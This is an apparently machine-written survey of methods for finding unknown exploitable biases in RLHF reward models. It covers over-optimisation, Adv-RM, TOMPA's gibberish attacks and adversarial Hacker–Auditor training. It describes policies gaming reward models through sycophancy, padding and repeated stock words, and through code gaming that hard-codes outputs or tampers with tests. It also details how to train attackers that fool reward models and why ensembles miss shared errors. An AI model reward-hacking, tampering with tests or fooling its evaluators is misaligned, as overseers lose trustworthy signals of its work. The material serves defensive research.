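# Finding unknown exploitable features in reward models without prior hypotheses

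## Reward models, their known biases, and what counts as a new one

A reward model (RM) is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, its estimate of how good the answer is. Developers train it on comparisons in which people, or another AI model, picked the better of two answers. They then use its scores to train the policy, the language model that will write answers for users. Researchers call the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes training the reward model and training the policy as the second and third of three steps, after teaching a language model to follow instructions.

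RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. For mathematics and code, developers mostly use verifiable rewards, where a program checks the answer. Counselling and creative writing have no answer that a program can check. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* that preference reward models remain valuable there because they can pick up qualities that nobody has managed to write down. The drawback is that, without a written list of what a reward model rewards, nobody knows everything it rewards wrongly.

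A bias is an attribute of answers, such as ending with a summary, that raises the reward model's score even though it does not make people like the answer more. An exploit is a bias, or a pattern of text, that a policy can use to gain reward without giving better answers.

### From comparisons to scores

Each training example for a reward model holds a prompt x, the answer y⁺ that the annotator preferred and the answer y⁻ that lost. The link between such choices and a score r(x, y) is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

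P(y⁺ beats y⁻) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training adjusts the network so that the formula gives high probability to the choices annotators made. If two answers score 3 and 1, the gap is 2 and the formula gives 1 / (1 + e^(−2)), or about 0.88, so the model predicts that people would pick the first answer 88% of the time. A gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of zero gives 50%. Scores of 103 and 101 would also give 88%, since only the difference enters the formula.

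Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that many scoring functions explain the same preference data, however large the sample, so a feature that merely accompanies quality can look the same as one that matters. Such features are common in real data. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 examples from a data collection used to train many leading open reward models. When only one of the two answers used list-style structure, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time, so a reward model that learns to favor lists would fit these comparisons fairly well.

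### Training a policy against the score

The policy's training objective has two parts:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first part is the average score of the policy's answers, and the second is the KL penalty. KL divergence measures how far the policy π's probability distribution over answers has moved from that of π_ref, the model it started as, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. The reward model was trained on the starting model's answers, and *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the penalty as a way to keep the policy close to that training distribution.

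This objective has an exact solution, in which the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β). The exponential can greatly amplify a small bias. Suppose a stock phrase appears in one answer in a thousand, and the reward model gives it one undeserved point but otherwise scores answers with and without it alike. With β at 0.5, the best policy multiplies the odds of the phrase by e², about 7, and the phrase stays below 1% of answers. With β at 0.1, the factor is e¹⁰, about 22,000, and the phrase appears in 96% of answers. Practical training stops short of the optimum but shifts the policy in the same direction.

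A reward model can score a false answer above a true one when the false answer is longer and more heavily formatted. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) gives an example in which the reward model FsfairX scored two answers to the question of why leaves change colour in autumn. One answer was short and correct. The other was long, with bold text and several paragraphs, and it invented an "autumn hormone". The false answer scored −3.0312 and the true one −3.0468. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that gap is a preference of only 50.4% for the false answer, but it can have a much larger effect in training. In GRPO, a common training algorithm, the policy writes a group of answers to each prompt, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. The original version also divides by the spread of scores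 within the group, which magnifies a tiny gap when the scores are close together. Over thousands of prompts, the policy learns to use this kind of formatting, and perhaps to invent facts.

If this goes on too long, the score keeps rising while real quality falls, which is called over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gave the classic measurement. Human labels were too expensive, so a large "gold" reward model labelled 100,000 comparisons instead. The researchers trained smaller proxy models on those labels, optimised policies against the proxies, and tracked the gold score, which rose and then fell. It followed d(α − βd) when the policy drew n answers and kept the one with the highest proxy score, and d(α − β log d) under reinforcement learning. Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β are fitted constants (this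 β is unrelated to the penalty weight). In the first case, the gain in gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance.

Random error alone would not produce this curve. If the proxy score equals true quality plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves of equal width, then selecting for a higher proxy score still raises true quality, by half as much as the score. Gao and colleagues note that the fall in their data means the errors have some other shape, such as scores that are badly wrong on answers unlike the training examples. Their KL penalty did not help much. It acted like stopping early on the same curve, though they warn that this result may depend on training settings.

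More data of the same kind improves results only slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) found that the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of the KL budget or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Collecting ten times as many comparisons therefore raises the useful KL budget by only about 2.3 units. Their formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons.

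Current models behave the same way. Baldo and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter policy for 200 steps against a reward model for short stories. The reward rose throughout, but the policy's score on an outside writing benchmark peaked at 58.9 and then fell to about 56. By the end, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

### Biases that researchers named first

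Researchers found the best-known biases by suspecting them and then testing for them. Singhal and colleagues (2023) documented the standard example, that reward rises with length. Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed that preference models often score agreement with the user above a correct answer. This bias is called sycophancy, and Perez and colleagues had already described it in trained language models. Li and colleagues (2024) reported a bias toward lists, and Zhang and colleagues found similar formatting biases toward bold text, emojis and exclamation marks. Leng and colleagues (2025) tested for overconfidence by attaching confidence ratings to answers and recording how the scores changed.

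Bharadwaj and colleagues added jargon and vagueness to the list of known biases. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* compared ten open reward models and found that those built on Llama favour words of "agency" while those built on Gemma favour "communion". Test suites now cover many biases at once. According to *BiasReducer* (2026), JudgeBiasBench covers length, authority, beauty, assertiveness, sycophancy, sentiment and concreteness under superficial quality alone.

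Reward models still have biases that researchers have already identified. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) measured biases in four recent reward models, including the leader of the RewardBench 2 ranking, and an older one built on the DeBERTa network.

| Reward model | Right answer beats wrong, concise (%) | Right answer beats wrong, verbose (%) | Loss when the right answer hedges (points) | Sides with a mistaken user (%) | Average style correlation | Gap between first and last position, maths (points) |
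|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 83.7 | 9.4 | 63.3 | 0.10 | 37.2 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 | 30.6 | 43.1 | 0.12 | 4.4 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 | 71.0 | 23.1 | 23.7 | 0.09 | 7.5 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 | 56.2 | 22.6 | 58.3 | 0.08 | 18.2 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 | 67.7 | 27.1 | 30.8 | 0.11 | 24.3 |

The length test used school mathematics questions, each with a wrong answer, a right answer of similar length (about 170 words on average) and a padded right answer (about 480 words). A reward model with no length bias would pick the right answer equally often whether or not it was padded. DeBERTa shows the old bias toward long answers, and padding the right answer raises its accuracy from chance to 84%. The four newer models show the reverse, and the accuracy of AllenAI's model drops by 25 points when the right answer is padded. Their makers had curated the training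 data against verbosity and seem to have overcorrected. However, on open-ended prompts from another benchmark, all three Skywork models still gave somewhat higher scores to longer answers to the same prompt, so the reversal doesn't apply to every kind of prompt.

The bias toward confident answers persists in almost every test. Putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of a right answer raised the rate at which it lost to a wrong one by 22.6 points on average. When both answers were wrong, Skywork-Llama-8B chose the hedged version in 0.7% of mathematics questions. A notable exception was AllenAI's model, which preferred the hedged wrong answer 63% of the time on a dataset of plausible-sounding trivia. To test sycophancy, Fein and colleagues kept only questions that the reward model got right unaided, then had the user suggest a wrong answer. The reward models preferred the answer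 that agreed with the user between 24% and 63% of the time.

Two of the reported biases were new for reward models: a preference for model-specific style and a preference for answers in certain positions. To measure the first, the researchers compared the probability of each of 4,800 answers under one language model with its probability under nine others, and correlated the result with the reward. The average correlations were weak, around 0.1, but all five reward models gave higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. To measure the second, they changed the position of the correct option in the prompt's list. DeBERTa favoured the last option, while the other four favoured the first. This effect was strong in mathematics but often very small on general knowledge.

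The same study tried a simple repair. It subtracted the network's average internal activation over examples without the bias from the average over examples with it, then removed the resulting direction from the final layer. This recovered most of AllenAI's loss on verbose answers (56.2% to 75.5%) and nearly eliminated the penalty on hedging. It failed on sycophancy. In AllenAI's model on mathematics questions, agreement with users who were wrong rose from 75.6% to 88.7%, while helpful agreement with users who were right fell from 96.3% to 27.6%. The repair also needs labelled examples of the bias, so it only works on biases that someone has already identified.

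### How open a search can be

Searching "without prior hypotheses" is a matter of degree. The mildest version drops the list of suspected attributes. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) do this by showing a language model a set of answers with their scores and asking which attributes the high-scoring answers share. They do not tell the model that the purpose is to find biases, because its training data presumably covers length and sycophancy biases and it would propose them again. The researchers still wrote the 20 conversation topics by hand, and the method can find only attributes that can be described in a sentence and added or removed with a small edit.

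Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) offer another way to search for biases without a list of suspects. A network represents a piece of text as a vector h of perhaps several thousand numbers, its activations, and a single number rarely corresponds to anything a person could name. An SAE is a small second network that maps h to a much longer vector f = ReLU(Wh + b), where ReLU turns negative values into zero, and then rebuilds an approximation ĥ from f. Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² plus a penalty on the total size of f (some versions instead keep only the few largest entries). The penalty forces most entries to zero, so each text activates only a handful of the thousands of entries, which are called features. A researcher or a language model reads the texts that activate a feature most and labels it, for example "apologises". This can reveal a feature nobody suspected in advance, but the label is still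 a guess, and a feature that tracks high rewards may not cause them.

A more open search also does not require the text to be readable, so it may return a string of odd tokens that scores very well and that no reader would have thought to describe. The most open kind also determines the subject matter, so no person decides which prompts are worth examining. Each step widens the range of what a method can discover but makes it harder to say what it found.

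### Four questions for a reported find

A reported exploit can pass some of these four tests and fail the rest: no earlier work named it, the feature by itself raises the score on fresh prompts, an independent judge rates the result as worse, and a policy learns to produce it in ordinary training.

A bias can be new to different degrees. Answer order was a familiar bias in language models long before Fein and colleagues found it in reward models, and Malik and colleagues had already noticed that reward models rank text from their own base family slightly higher. Both finds are new in a modest sense, because each is a known kind of fault in a kind of model where nobody had measured it. Wang and colleagues report a preference for triple spaces between words, which is new in a stronger sense because nothing in the catalogue resembles it.

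To show that a feature itself raises the score, researchers build counterfactual pairs (two answers to the same prompt that differ, as nearly as possible, only in that feature) and average the difference in reward. The style correlations in *One Bias After Another* don't show this, since answers typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct may score well because they are good. A language model usually writes the pairs, and it may change more than the intended feature. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore rewrite each answer twice, first adding the feature and then removing it, so that both answers in the pair carry the rewriter's habits. A search through hundreds of candidate features will turn up some that look strong by luck, so they need to be tested on fresh prompts. Results also depend on the kind of prompt. In tests by Wang and colleagues, a leading reward model scored answers with lists higher on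 how-to questions but not across a broad mixture of prompts.

The judge is needed because a reward model's preference is not a fault if people share it. Wang and colleagues count an attribute as a bias only if it raises the average reward and the judge rejects it in more than half of comparisons. Structure shows why both conditions are necessary. The reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested chose the more structured answer 89.5% of the time, but they disagreed with the human majority in only about 15% of cases, because people liked the lists too. For vagueness and jargon, they disagreed more than 50% of the time. Most searches use a strong language model as the judge to save money, but a judge that shares the reward model's bias will fail to flag it. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiments, language-model judges picked the sycophantic answer roughly 75% to 85% of the time, while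 people picked it about half the time.

A policy does not always learn to exploit the biases of the reward model it is trained against. Skywork-Llama-8B, as the table shows, penalises hedging heavily. Yet when Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter policy against it for 600 steps, the policy's expressed confidence did not change. The answers became overconfident only when the researchers added a length penalty, and accuracy on open-ended trivia fell too. A policy can therefore leave a large, well-measured bias unexploited until a fix for a different bias changes the training. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found similarly uneven results where the reward came from written criteria. Policies learned to exploit a bias towards certain wording and another towards self-praise, but no exploitation appeared in two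 other settings, possibly because the policy almost never produced the behaviour before training. Training can reinforce only what the policy already writes occasionally, so triple spaces are less likely to be a problem in practice.

Conversely, some faults appear only across many conversations, so a judge of single answers would pass them. When Baldo and colleagues trained a counselling policy, the share of replies that opened with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. One such reply is harmless, as is one stray mention of a goblin in a chatbot's answer. The researchers then retrained the reward model on the original 30,000 comparisons plus about 15,000 aimed at the exploits they had found. Its accuracy on held-out comparisons barely changed, from 78.5% to 78.6%. A new policy exploited it again, mostly in ways the first had not.

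## Training a language model to attack a reward model

The simplest way to search for unknown exploits is to train a policy against the reward model for far too long and then read its outputs. This requires no prior hypothesis, and any exploit it finds is one that training can reach. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal et al., 2023) compared the outputs of heavily trained policies with the preference data behind them. An assistant policy used lists in about half of its answers, compared with about 8% of the answers in the data. Summaries of Reddit posts had doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original. A policy trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, probably because a summary with fewer claims is less likely to contain an error.

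Ordinary training against a reward model has two weaknesses as a way to search for exploits. Someone has to notice how the policy's answers change, and Eisenstein and colleagues picked out their patterns by hand. Also, a policy trained for too long may still write mostly decent answers. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025), a policy trained for three times its best number of steps often produced good answers with small quirks such as excessive formatting. Their method, Adv-RM, therefore rewards a model for causing reward model errors rather than for high scores. This requires an automatic sign that a high score is a mistake, since people can't read every answer during training.

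### Disagreement as a sign of error

Adv-RM treats disagreement between two reward models as a sign that a response exploits one of them. The evidence for using this sign comes largely from Eisenstein and colleagues, who pretrained five copies of a language model that differed only in their random seeds, then trained five reward models from each. The 25 reward models had similar accuracy on held-out comparisons. At the largest size, they averaged 71.4% on Reddit summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two reward models with different pretraining seeds scored the same 16 candidate answers, their top-scoring answers differed more than half the time. Training a policy against one reward model reduced agreement between them further, especially under a weak KL penalty.

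When one reward model scores an answer far too high, others often score it lower. Developers usually use this as a defence, by averaging several reward models (an ensemble) or subtracting a penalty when their scores differ. Adv-RM instead trains a language model to produce answers on which the scores differ.

Disagreement between reward models seems to predict an answer's quality only when it is extreme. Bukharin and colleagues trained two reward models on labels from a larger "gold" model, then measured the correlation between the two models' disagreement and the gold score. It was −0.05 on ordinary answers and −0.70 on answers from a trained attacker.

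### How Adv-RM works

The method needs a target reward model R1, a second reward model R2, and an attacker, which starts as an ordinary instruction-following model (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct). The researchers rescale both reward models to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For each prompt x they also compute a threshold T(x), the average score that R1 gives to the starting model's own answers. The attacker then trains on this reward:

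R_adv = R1 − λR2 if R1 > T(x), and R1 − C otherwise

The weight λ is well above 1 (the researchers tried 8, 10 and 12), which pushes the attacker towards answers that R2 scores as bad. A simpler reward, the size of the gap between R1 and R2, could also favour answers that both models score as good but by different amounts. C is a large constant, 25 in the experiments, meant to make any answer below the threshold a bad outcome for the attacker.

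Suppose λ is 10, T(x) is 0.2, and the attacker writes four answers to one prompt (the scores are invented):

| Answer | R1 | R2 | Above threshold? | Attack reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and correct | 1.0 | 0.9 | Yes | 1.0 − 9.0 = −8.0 |
| Passable | 0.3 | 0.1 | Yes | 0.3 − 1.0 = −0.7 |
| Sensible opening, then gibberish | 0.5 | −2.0 | Yes | 0.5 + 20.0 = 20.5 |
| Gibberish throughout | −1.0 | −3.0 | No | −1.0 − 25.0 = −26.0 |

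The training algorithm, RLOO, compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the other three. The third answer is 32.1 points above that average, so training makes it much more likely, while the fourth is 29.9 points below. Without the threshold, the fourth answer would have had the highest reward, −1.0 + 30.0 = 29.0. The attacker would then have learned to write text that both reward models reject, which is not an exploit.

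A filter then checks every answer the attacker wrote during training. It keeps an answer only if R1 scores it above T(x) and its value of R1 − λR2 has a z-score above 1.96, meaning it is more than 1.96 standard deviations above the average for the starting model's answers. If that average is 0 and the standard deviation is 9, the third answer passes with a z-score of 20.5 / 9, or about 2.3, while the passable answer fails.

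Of the 20.5 points, 20 come from R2's low score and half a point comes from the score given by R1, the target. Adv-RM therefore favours answers that R2 scores as terrible, even if R1 scores them only somewhat better than average.

### What the attack found

The first test was synthetic, like the one Gao and colleagues used. The researchers relabelled a preference dataset using a 70-billion-parameter reward model from NVIDIA (Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward) as the gold judge, then trained two 8-billion-parameter reward models on the new labels. An attack succeeded if the target reward model preferred one answer of a pair and the judge preferred the other. Success rates on test prompts were 7.6% for plain over-optimisation, 18.8% for TextFooler (an older attack that swaps words for synonyms) and 100% for Adv-RM. Under a stricter criterion, the target had to score the answer above average while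 the judge scored it more than 1.96 standard deviations below average. The rates were then 1.3% for over-optimisation, zero for TextFooler and 100% for Adv-RM.

This test favours Adv-RM because R2 was trained on the judge's labels, so it approximated the judge. The ablations are still informative. On training prompts under the strict criterion, Adv-RM succeeded 92.9% of the time. Its success rate fell to 73.3% without the filter, to 16.4% with equal weights on the two reward models, and to zero without the threshold.

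The harder test used three reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench at the time. Four people judged 50 samples per method without knowing which method had produced which answer. Two language models judged answers to 128 prompts, and their verdict counted only if it stayed the same when the order of the two answers was swapped.

| Target | Search method | Success, people (%) | Success, DeepSeek-R1 (%) | Success, Llama 405B (%) |
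|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Gemma 27B | Over-optimisation | 20.0 | 32 | 14 |
| Skywork-Gemma 27B | Adv-RM | 100.0 | 99 | 99 |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | Over-optimisation | 23.6 | 7 | 3 |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | Adv-RM | 83.0 | 71 | 24 |
| Nemotron 340B | Over-optimisation | 17.7 | 23 | 19 |
| Nemotron 340B | Adv-RM | 78.9 | 76 | 82 |

Adv-RM beats over-optimisation by a wide margin under every judge, but the judges disagree about the 70-billion-parameter target. People confirmed 83% of those attacks, while Llama 405B confirmed only 24%. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that the adversarial answers may fool the judges as well, which is plausible here because the target and the judge both come from the Llama 3.1 family and could share a weakness. The rule about swapped answers may also explain part of the gap, because an inconsistent verdict counts as a failed attack. Model judges can also overcount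 successful attacks. For TextFooler against the Skywork model, DeepSeek-R1 reported 56% success where people found about 20%. A search that relied on a single model judge could therefore have missed most of the failures in one target and reported false ones in another.

Each target model had its own weakness. The Skywork model could give high scores to answers that just repeated the prompt. The 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model rewarded long texts with nonsense in the middle, and the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron model gave surprisingly high scores to answers with no punctuation. The attacks rarely worked on the other models. There was some weak transfer involving the Skywork model, but none between the two Nemotron models. These weaknesses therefore look specific to individual reward models, unlike the length and confidence biases that recur across model families, and each new reward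 model would need its own attack.

### Retraining on the attacks

Because the attack succeeds so often, its output can serve as training data without new human labels. Bukharin and colleagues paired about 1,000 adversarial answers with ordinary answers to the same prompts, marked the ordinary ones as preferred, and retrained the reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Policies trained against the new reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as before, although their best quality rose only slightly. Adding more than about 1,000 examples made results worse, which the researchers attributed to a lack of variety in the attacker's answers. If that's right, the attacker tends to find one weakness and keep exploiting it, which limits the method's usefulness for discovering exploits.

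A reward model may still have weaknesses even if the same attack fails after two rounds. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, point out that nobody tried standard attacks on Adv-RM's retrained models. In their experiments, training against one kind of attack often failed to protect against others. They also warn that a reward model can look more robust than it is when the attacker's search budget is small. Their attacks score up to 256 candidate edits at each of up to 512 steps.

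The gain in stability may also come partly from simply having more varied bad examples. RRM, an earlier method that adds answers from unrelated prompts, also performed well in the same tests, though training against Adv-RM's reward models stayed stable for longer.

Two rounds of Adv-RM took 672 hours of A100 GPU time, compared with 224 for ordinary RLHF. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) uses the reward model's scores to guide the search for failures, so it doesn't need a separately trained attacker.

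### Attacking with gibberish

Adv-RM's attacker starts from a model that writes normal language, and the attacks it finds remain mostly readable. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) removes that restriction with a method called TOMPA. TOMPA also trains an attacker by reinforcement learning, but places a fixed scrambling step between the attacker and the reward model. The attacker writes a normal answer, the scrambling step replaces each token (a word or piece of a word) with another, and the reward model scores the resulting nonsense. That score is the attacker's only reward. TOMPA uses no second reward model or KL penalty, and it doesn't need access to the target's internals. Over many training steps, the attacker learns which of its own words turn into high-scoring nonsense.

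The researchers trained on 10,000 prompts from real conversations and tested on 100 others, with eight attacks per prompt. They attacked two 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward models, one built on Llama and the other on Qwen. The Llama version had ranked first on RewardBench 2. An attack succeeded if it outscored GPT-5's answer to the same prompt.

| Text scored | Llama-based model, mean score | Success (%) | Qwen-based model, mean score | Success (%) |
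|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | +17.48 | – | +8.12 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0.0 | −7.94 | 1.0 |
| TOMPA, tokens read with another model's vocabulary | +33.64 | 97.6 | +16.86 | 97.9 |
| TOMPA, shuffled vocabulary | +43.78 | 100.0 | +14.81 | 92.9 |

The high scores come from the search. Random tokens served as a control: if a reward model gave unpredictable scores to strange text, they would sometimes beat GPT-5, and they almost never did. Scrambling alone doesn't explain the result either. Before training, the shuffled-vocabulary attacks on the Llama-based model averaged −18.15, well below random tokens, and about 1% succeeded.

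The winning texts mix fragments of several languages with programming terms and are highly repetitive. One response to a request for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog consisted largely of repeated code names such as "Concat". It scored +43.75, while GPT-5's story scored +30.63.

Zhang and colleagues then truncated the attacks that had averaged +33.64 on the Llama-based model to see where the score came from. The shortest pieces scored below zero, and longer ones fluctuated at modest positive values. At 1,792 tokens the average was about +7, still well below GPT-5's answers, but at the full 2,048 tokens it was above +30.

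The jump means that no single fragment carries a bonus, because such a fragment would work on its own and repeating it would raise the score gradually. A search that tries only short strings would miss an exploit like this one. The jump also makes it harder to tell what the reward model is responding to. TOMPA concludes that the effect depends on length, but the attacker trained with a limit of 2,048 tokens and was scored only on complete texts, so it may have tuned the ending to work at exactly that point. Reward models of this type usually compute their score at the final token, which could give the ending a special influence. Cutting text off the end changes both the length and the ending, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Attaching the last 256 tokens to a much shorter text would help separate them. A sparse autoencoder might show which internal features are active when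 the score jumps, but TOMPA treats the reward model as a black box.

### An attacker paired with a detector

Where TOMPA ignores the reward model's internals, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, read them during the attack. Their method trains two models against each other. The Hacker is a policy that tries to score well by exploiting the reward model. The Auditor is a small network that takes the activations of the reward model's next-to-last layer and estimates the probability A that an answer is genuinely good. The Hacker maximises

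R + 0.5 · log A − 0.1 · KL

so it earns more for exploits that the Auditor misses. An answer that the Auditor considers 90% likely to be genuine loses about 0.05 points, and one at 5% loses 1.5. The KL term keeps the Hacker close to ordinary language and would rule out anything like TOMPA's gibberish.

The Auditor needs examples of both genuine answers and exploits. The genuine examples are answers that annotators preferred. Some of the Hacker's answers are also good, so the researchers rank its answers by a suspicion score, S = (1 − C) · G, to find likely exploits. G is the Hacker's score minus the preferred answer's score, divided by the gap between the preferred and rejected answers' scores. If the rejected answer scores 1, the preferred answer 2 and the Hacker's answer 4, G is 2. C measures how closely the direction from the rejected answer to the Hacker's answer, in the reward model's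 activations, matches the direction from the rejected answer to the preferred one. When G is 2, a C of 0.1 gives a suspicion score of 1.8, which suggests an exploit, while a C of 0.95 gives only 0.1.

After this contest, ordinary policy training uses the Auditor by changing the reward from R to R · A^γ, with γ set to 2 or 3. In one test where all the answers had high rewards, R barely separated genuine answers from exploits, with averages of 0.91 and 0.89. The average A was 0.89 for genuine answers and 0.21 for exploits. With γ at 2, an answer with A = 0.89 keeps 79% of its reward, and one with A = 0.21 keeps 4%.

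Beigi and colleagues tested the method on sycophancy, length and "code gaming", in which a model hard-codes the expected outputs or tampers with the tests instead of solving the problem. With a Llama-3.1-8B policy, ordinary training produced a sycophancy rate of 67.6% and a code-gaming rate of 56.9%. Adv-RM's retraining reduced these to 47.6% and 36.4%, and the Auditor reduced them to 36.4% and 18.4%.

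These are good results for a defence, but all three exploits were already known, and each came with its own measure of success. The results don't show that the Hacker can discover an exploit nobody has thought of, or that anyone would notice if it did. A Hacker trained only on code gaming also became more sycophantic, with its sycophancy rate rising from 36.2% to 58.7%, which suggests that an attacker can pick up exploits outside its training task. The researchers could see this because they were already measuring sycophancy.

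The Auditor's performance on unfamiliar exploits gives a better idea of what it could contribute to an open search. AUC is the probability that a detector ranks a random genuine answer above a random exploit, where 0.5 is guessing. The Auditor's AUC was 0.79 to 0.84 on the exploits it trained on. It did almost as well when it trained on sycophancy and was tested on length, or the reverse (0.75 to 0.77), but much worse when code gaming was involved in only training or only testing (0.55 to 0.62). Its AUC on a new exploit could fall anywhere in that range.

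### Errors that every reward model shares

Beigi and colleagues attribute Adv-RM's weaker results on these tasks to reward models learning the same biases when they are trained on similar preference data. Two such models won't disagree about a sycophantic or padded answer, so a search for disagreement will miss it. Bukharin and colleagues, who introduced Adv-RM, also note that it can miss an adversarial answer if all the reward models wrongly score it as good.

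The exploits that Eisenstein and colleagues found fit this account. Reddit summaries grew longer and factual summaries lost their numbers whether the policy trained against any single member of the ensemble or against the average of all five. Lists rose to about half of the answers when the policy trained against each of three members, and also when it trained against the average. Even separate pretraining had not made the reward models different enough for averaging to remove these exploits.

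More reward models would not solve the problem, as *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves. Leaving aside constants that depend only on the prompt, the paper writes each reward model's score as the true quality q plus an error e. Adding any amount h to the quality and subtracting h from every reward model's error leaves all the scores unchanged. If two reward models both give an answer 8 points, its quality may be 8, or it may be 3 with both scores 5 points too high, and the scores cannot distinguish the two cases. Telling them apart requires outside evidence, such as human judgement or a program that checks the answer, or a further assumption about the errors.

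Disagreement between reward models reveals less as their errors become more correlated. Suppose two reward models have errors with the same variance and a correlation of ρ. Averaging their scores leaves (1 + ρ)/2 of that variance, and the remaining (1 − ρ)/2 shows up as disagreement. With ρ at 0.9, 95% of the error variance remains after averaging and only 5% shows up as disagreement. In an audit of real reward models, a panel of four was equivalent to about one and a half independent ones. That figure may exaggerate the overlap, because the audit used another learned reward model as its reference for quality, and that model's mistakes look like errors shared by the whole panel.

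*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) gives a matching result for training. As an ensemble of reward models grows, a policy trained optimally against its average score approaches the policy that would result from using the average over all such reward models. The ensemble therefore protects the policy if that average equals true quality, but if the reward models share a bias, the average contains it and the policy learns it.

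The Auditor has the same limit. If annotators tended to prefer lists, a list-heavy answer differs from the rejected answer in the same direction as the preferred one does. C is then close to 1, the suspicion score is close to zero, and the answer never enters the Auditor's set of exploits. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss failures that come from the preference data itself. TOMPA doesn't need a second judge during its search because people can recognise gibberish at once, but this works only for text that is obviously strange.

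### From high-scoring examples to exploits

All of these methods produce examples, and the table puts the four tests for a reported exploit to each of them.

| Find | New? | Feature alone raises the score? | Judged worse? | Reached by ordinary training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adv-RM: repeated prompt, nonsense in long text, no punctuation | Yes, as weaknesses of these targets | Not tested | Yes, by people in 79–100% of cases | Not shown |
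| TOMPA: long gibberish | The texts are new, the general weakness is not | No short feature found | Yes, obviously | Unlikely |
| Adversarial Reward Auditing: sycophancy, length, code gaming | No | Not tested by the attack | Yes, by task measures | Yes |
| Over-optimisation (Eisenstein and colleagues): lists, long summaries, missing numbers | Partly | Not tested | Not feature by feature | Yes |

The attacks that found the most novel exploits have the weakest evidence that training would ever reach those exploits. Most of the exploits that training certainly reaches were already familiar.

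Adv-RM also leaves open whether the target rewards the features it found. It describes what the successful attacks have in common, but it does not score counterfactual pairs, such as good answers with and without their punctuation, which would be an easy way to settle the question. This matters because the attack reward favours anything that R2 penalises heavily and R1 penalises little or not at all. The 340-billion-parameter target may give a bonus for missing punctuation, or it may ignore punctuation and score only the content. In the second case, people would still judge the answer worse and the attack would still count as a success, but a policy would gain nothing by dropping its full stops.

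TOMPA has the opposite problem, since its texts earn an enormous bonus that would be hard for a policy to reach. In a similar case, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024, *Catastrophic Goodhart*) searched for a string of tokens that a 7-billion-parameter reward model would score highly, then calculated how much KL divergence a policy would need to use it. An ordinary chat model gave their best string a log-probability of about −1,340. Using the string in 1% of answers would add 13.35 nats (natural-log units) of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03 points. A policy could gain far more reward with the same KL divergence by choosing better ordinary answers.

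A rough version of that calculation for TOMPA uses the string in Kwa and colleagues' example, which had a log-probability of about −10 nats per token. At that rate, 2,048 tokens of gibberish would have a log-probability near −20,000 under an ordinary model. The best attack scores about 26 points higher than GPT-5's answers. Under the formula for the optimal policy, a bonus of 26 points multiplies the odds of a text by e^(26/β), where β is the weight of the KL penalty. When β is 0.05, that is e^520, far too little to offset a starting probability of e^−20,000. β would have to fall to about 0.0013 before the gibberish became worthwhile. The real threshold is probably higher, because TOMPA's texts are repetitive and repetition is easy for language models to predict. Some developers may also train with no KL penalty, but even then a policy would almost never write such texts without TOMPA's scrambling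 step.

The protection is weaker for errors in readable text, such as a bonus for repeating the prompt, because the starting model surely repeats the prompt now and then. With the theory of Monteiro Paes and colleagues, a researcher can check such an error without training anything. The researcher samples answers from the starting model (fewer than a thousand per prompt were usually enough), scores them with both the reward model and a trusted judge, and calculates how much true quality the optimal policy would gain or lose. The estimate misses any exploit that never appears in the sample, and the training algorithms tested in the paper fell well short of the optimum. But for an error like the repeated prompt, it would show whether the bonus is large enough to matter.

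## Searching inputs without training an attacker

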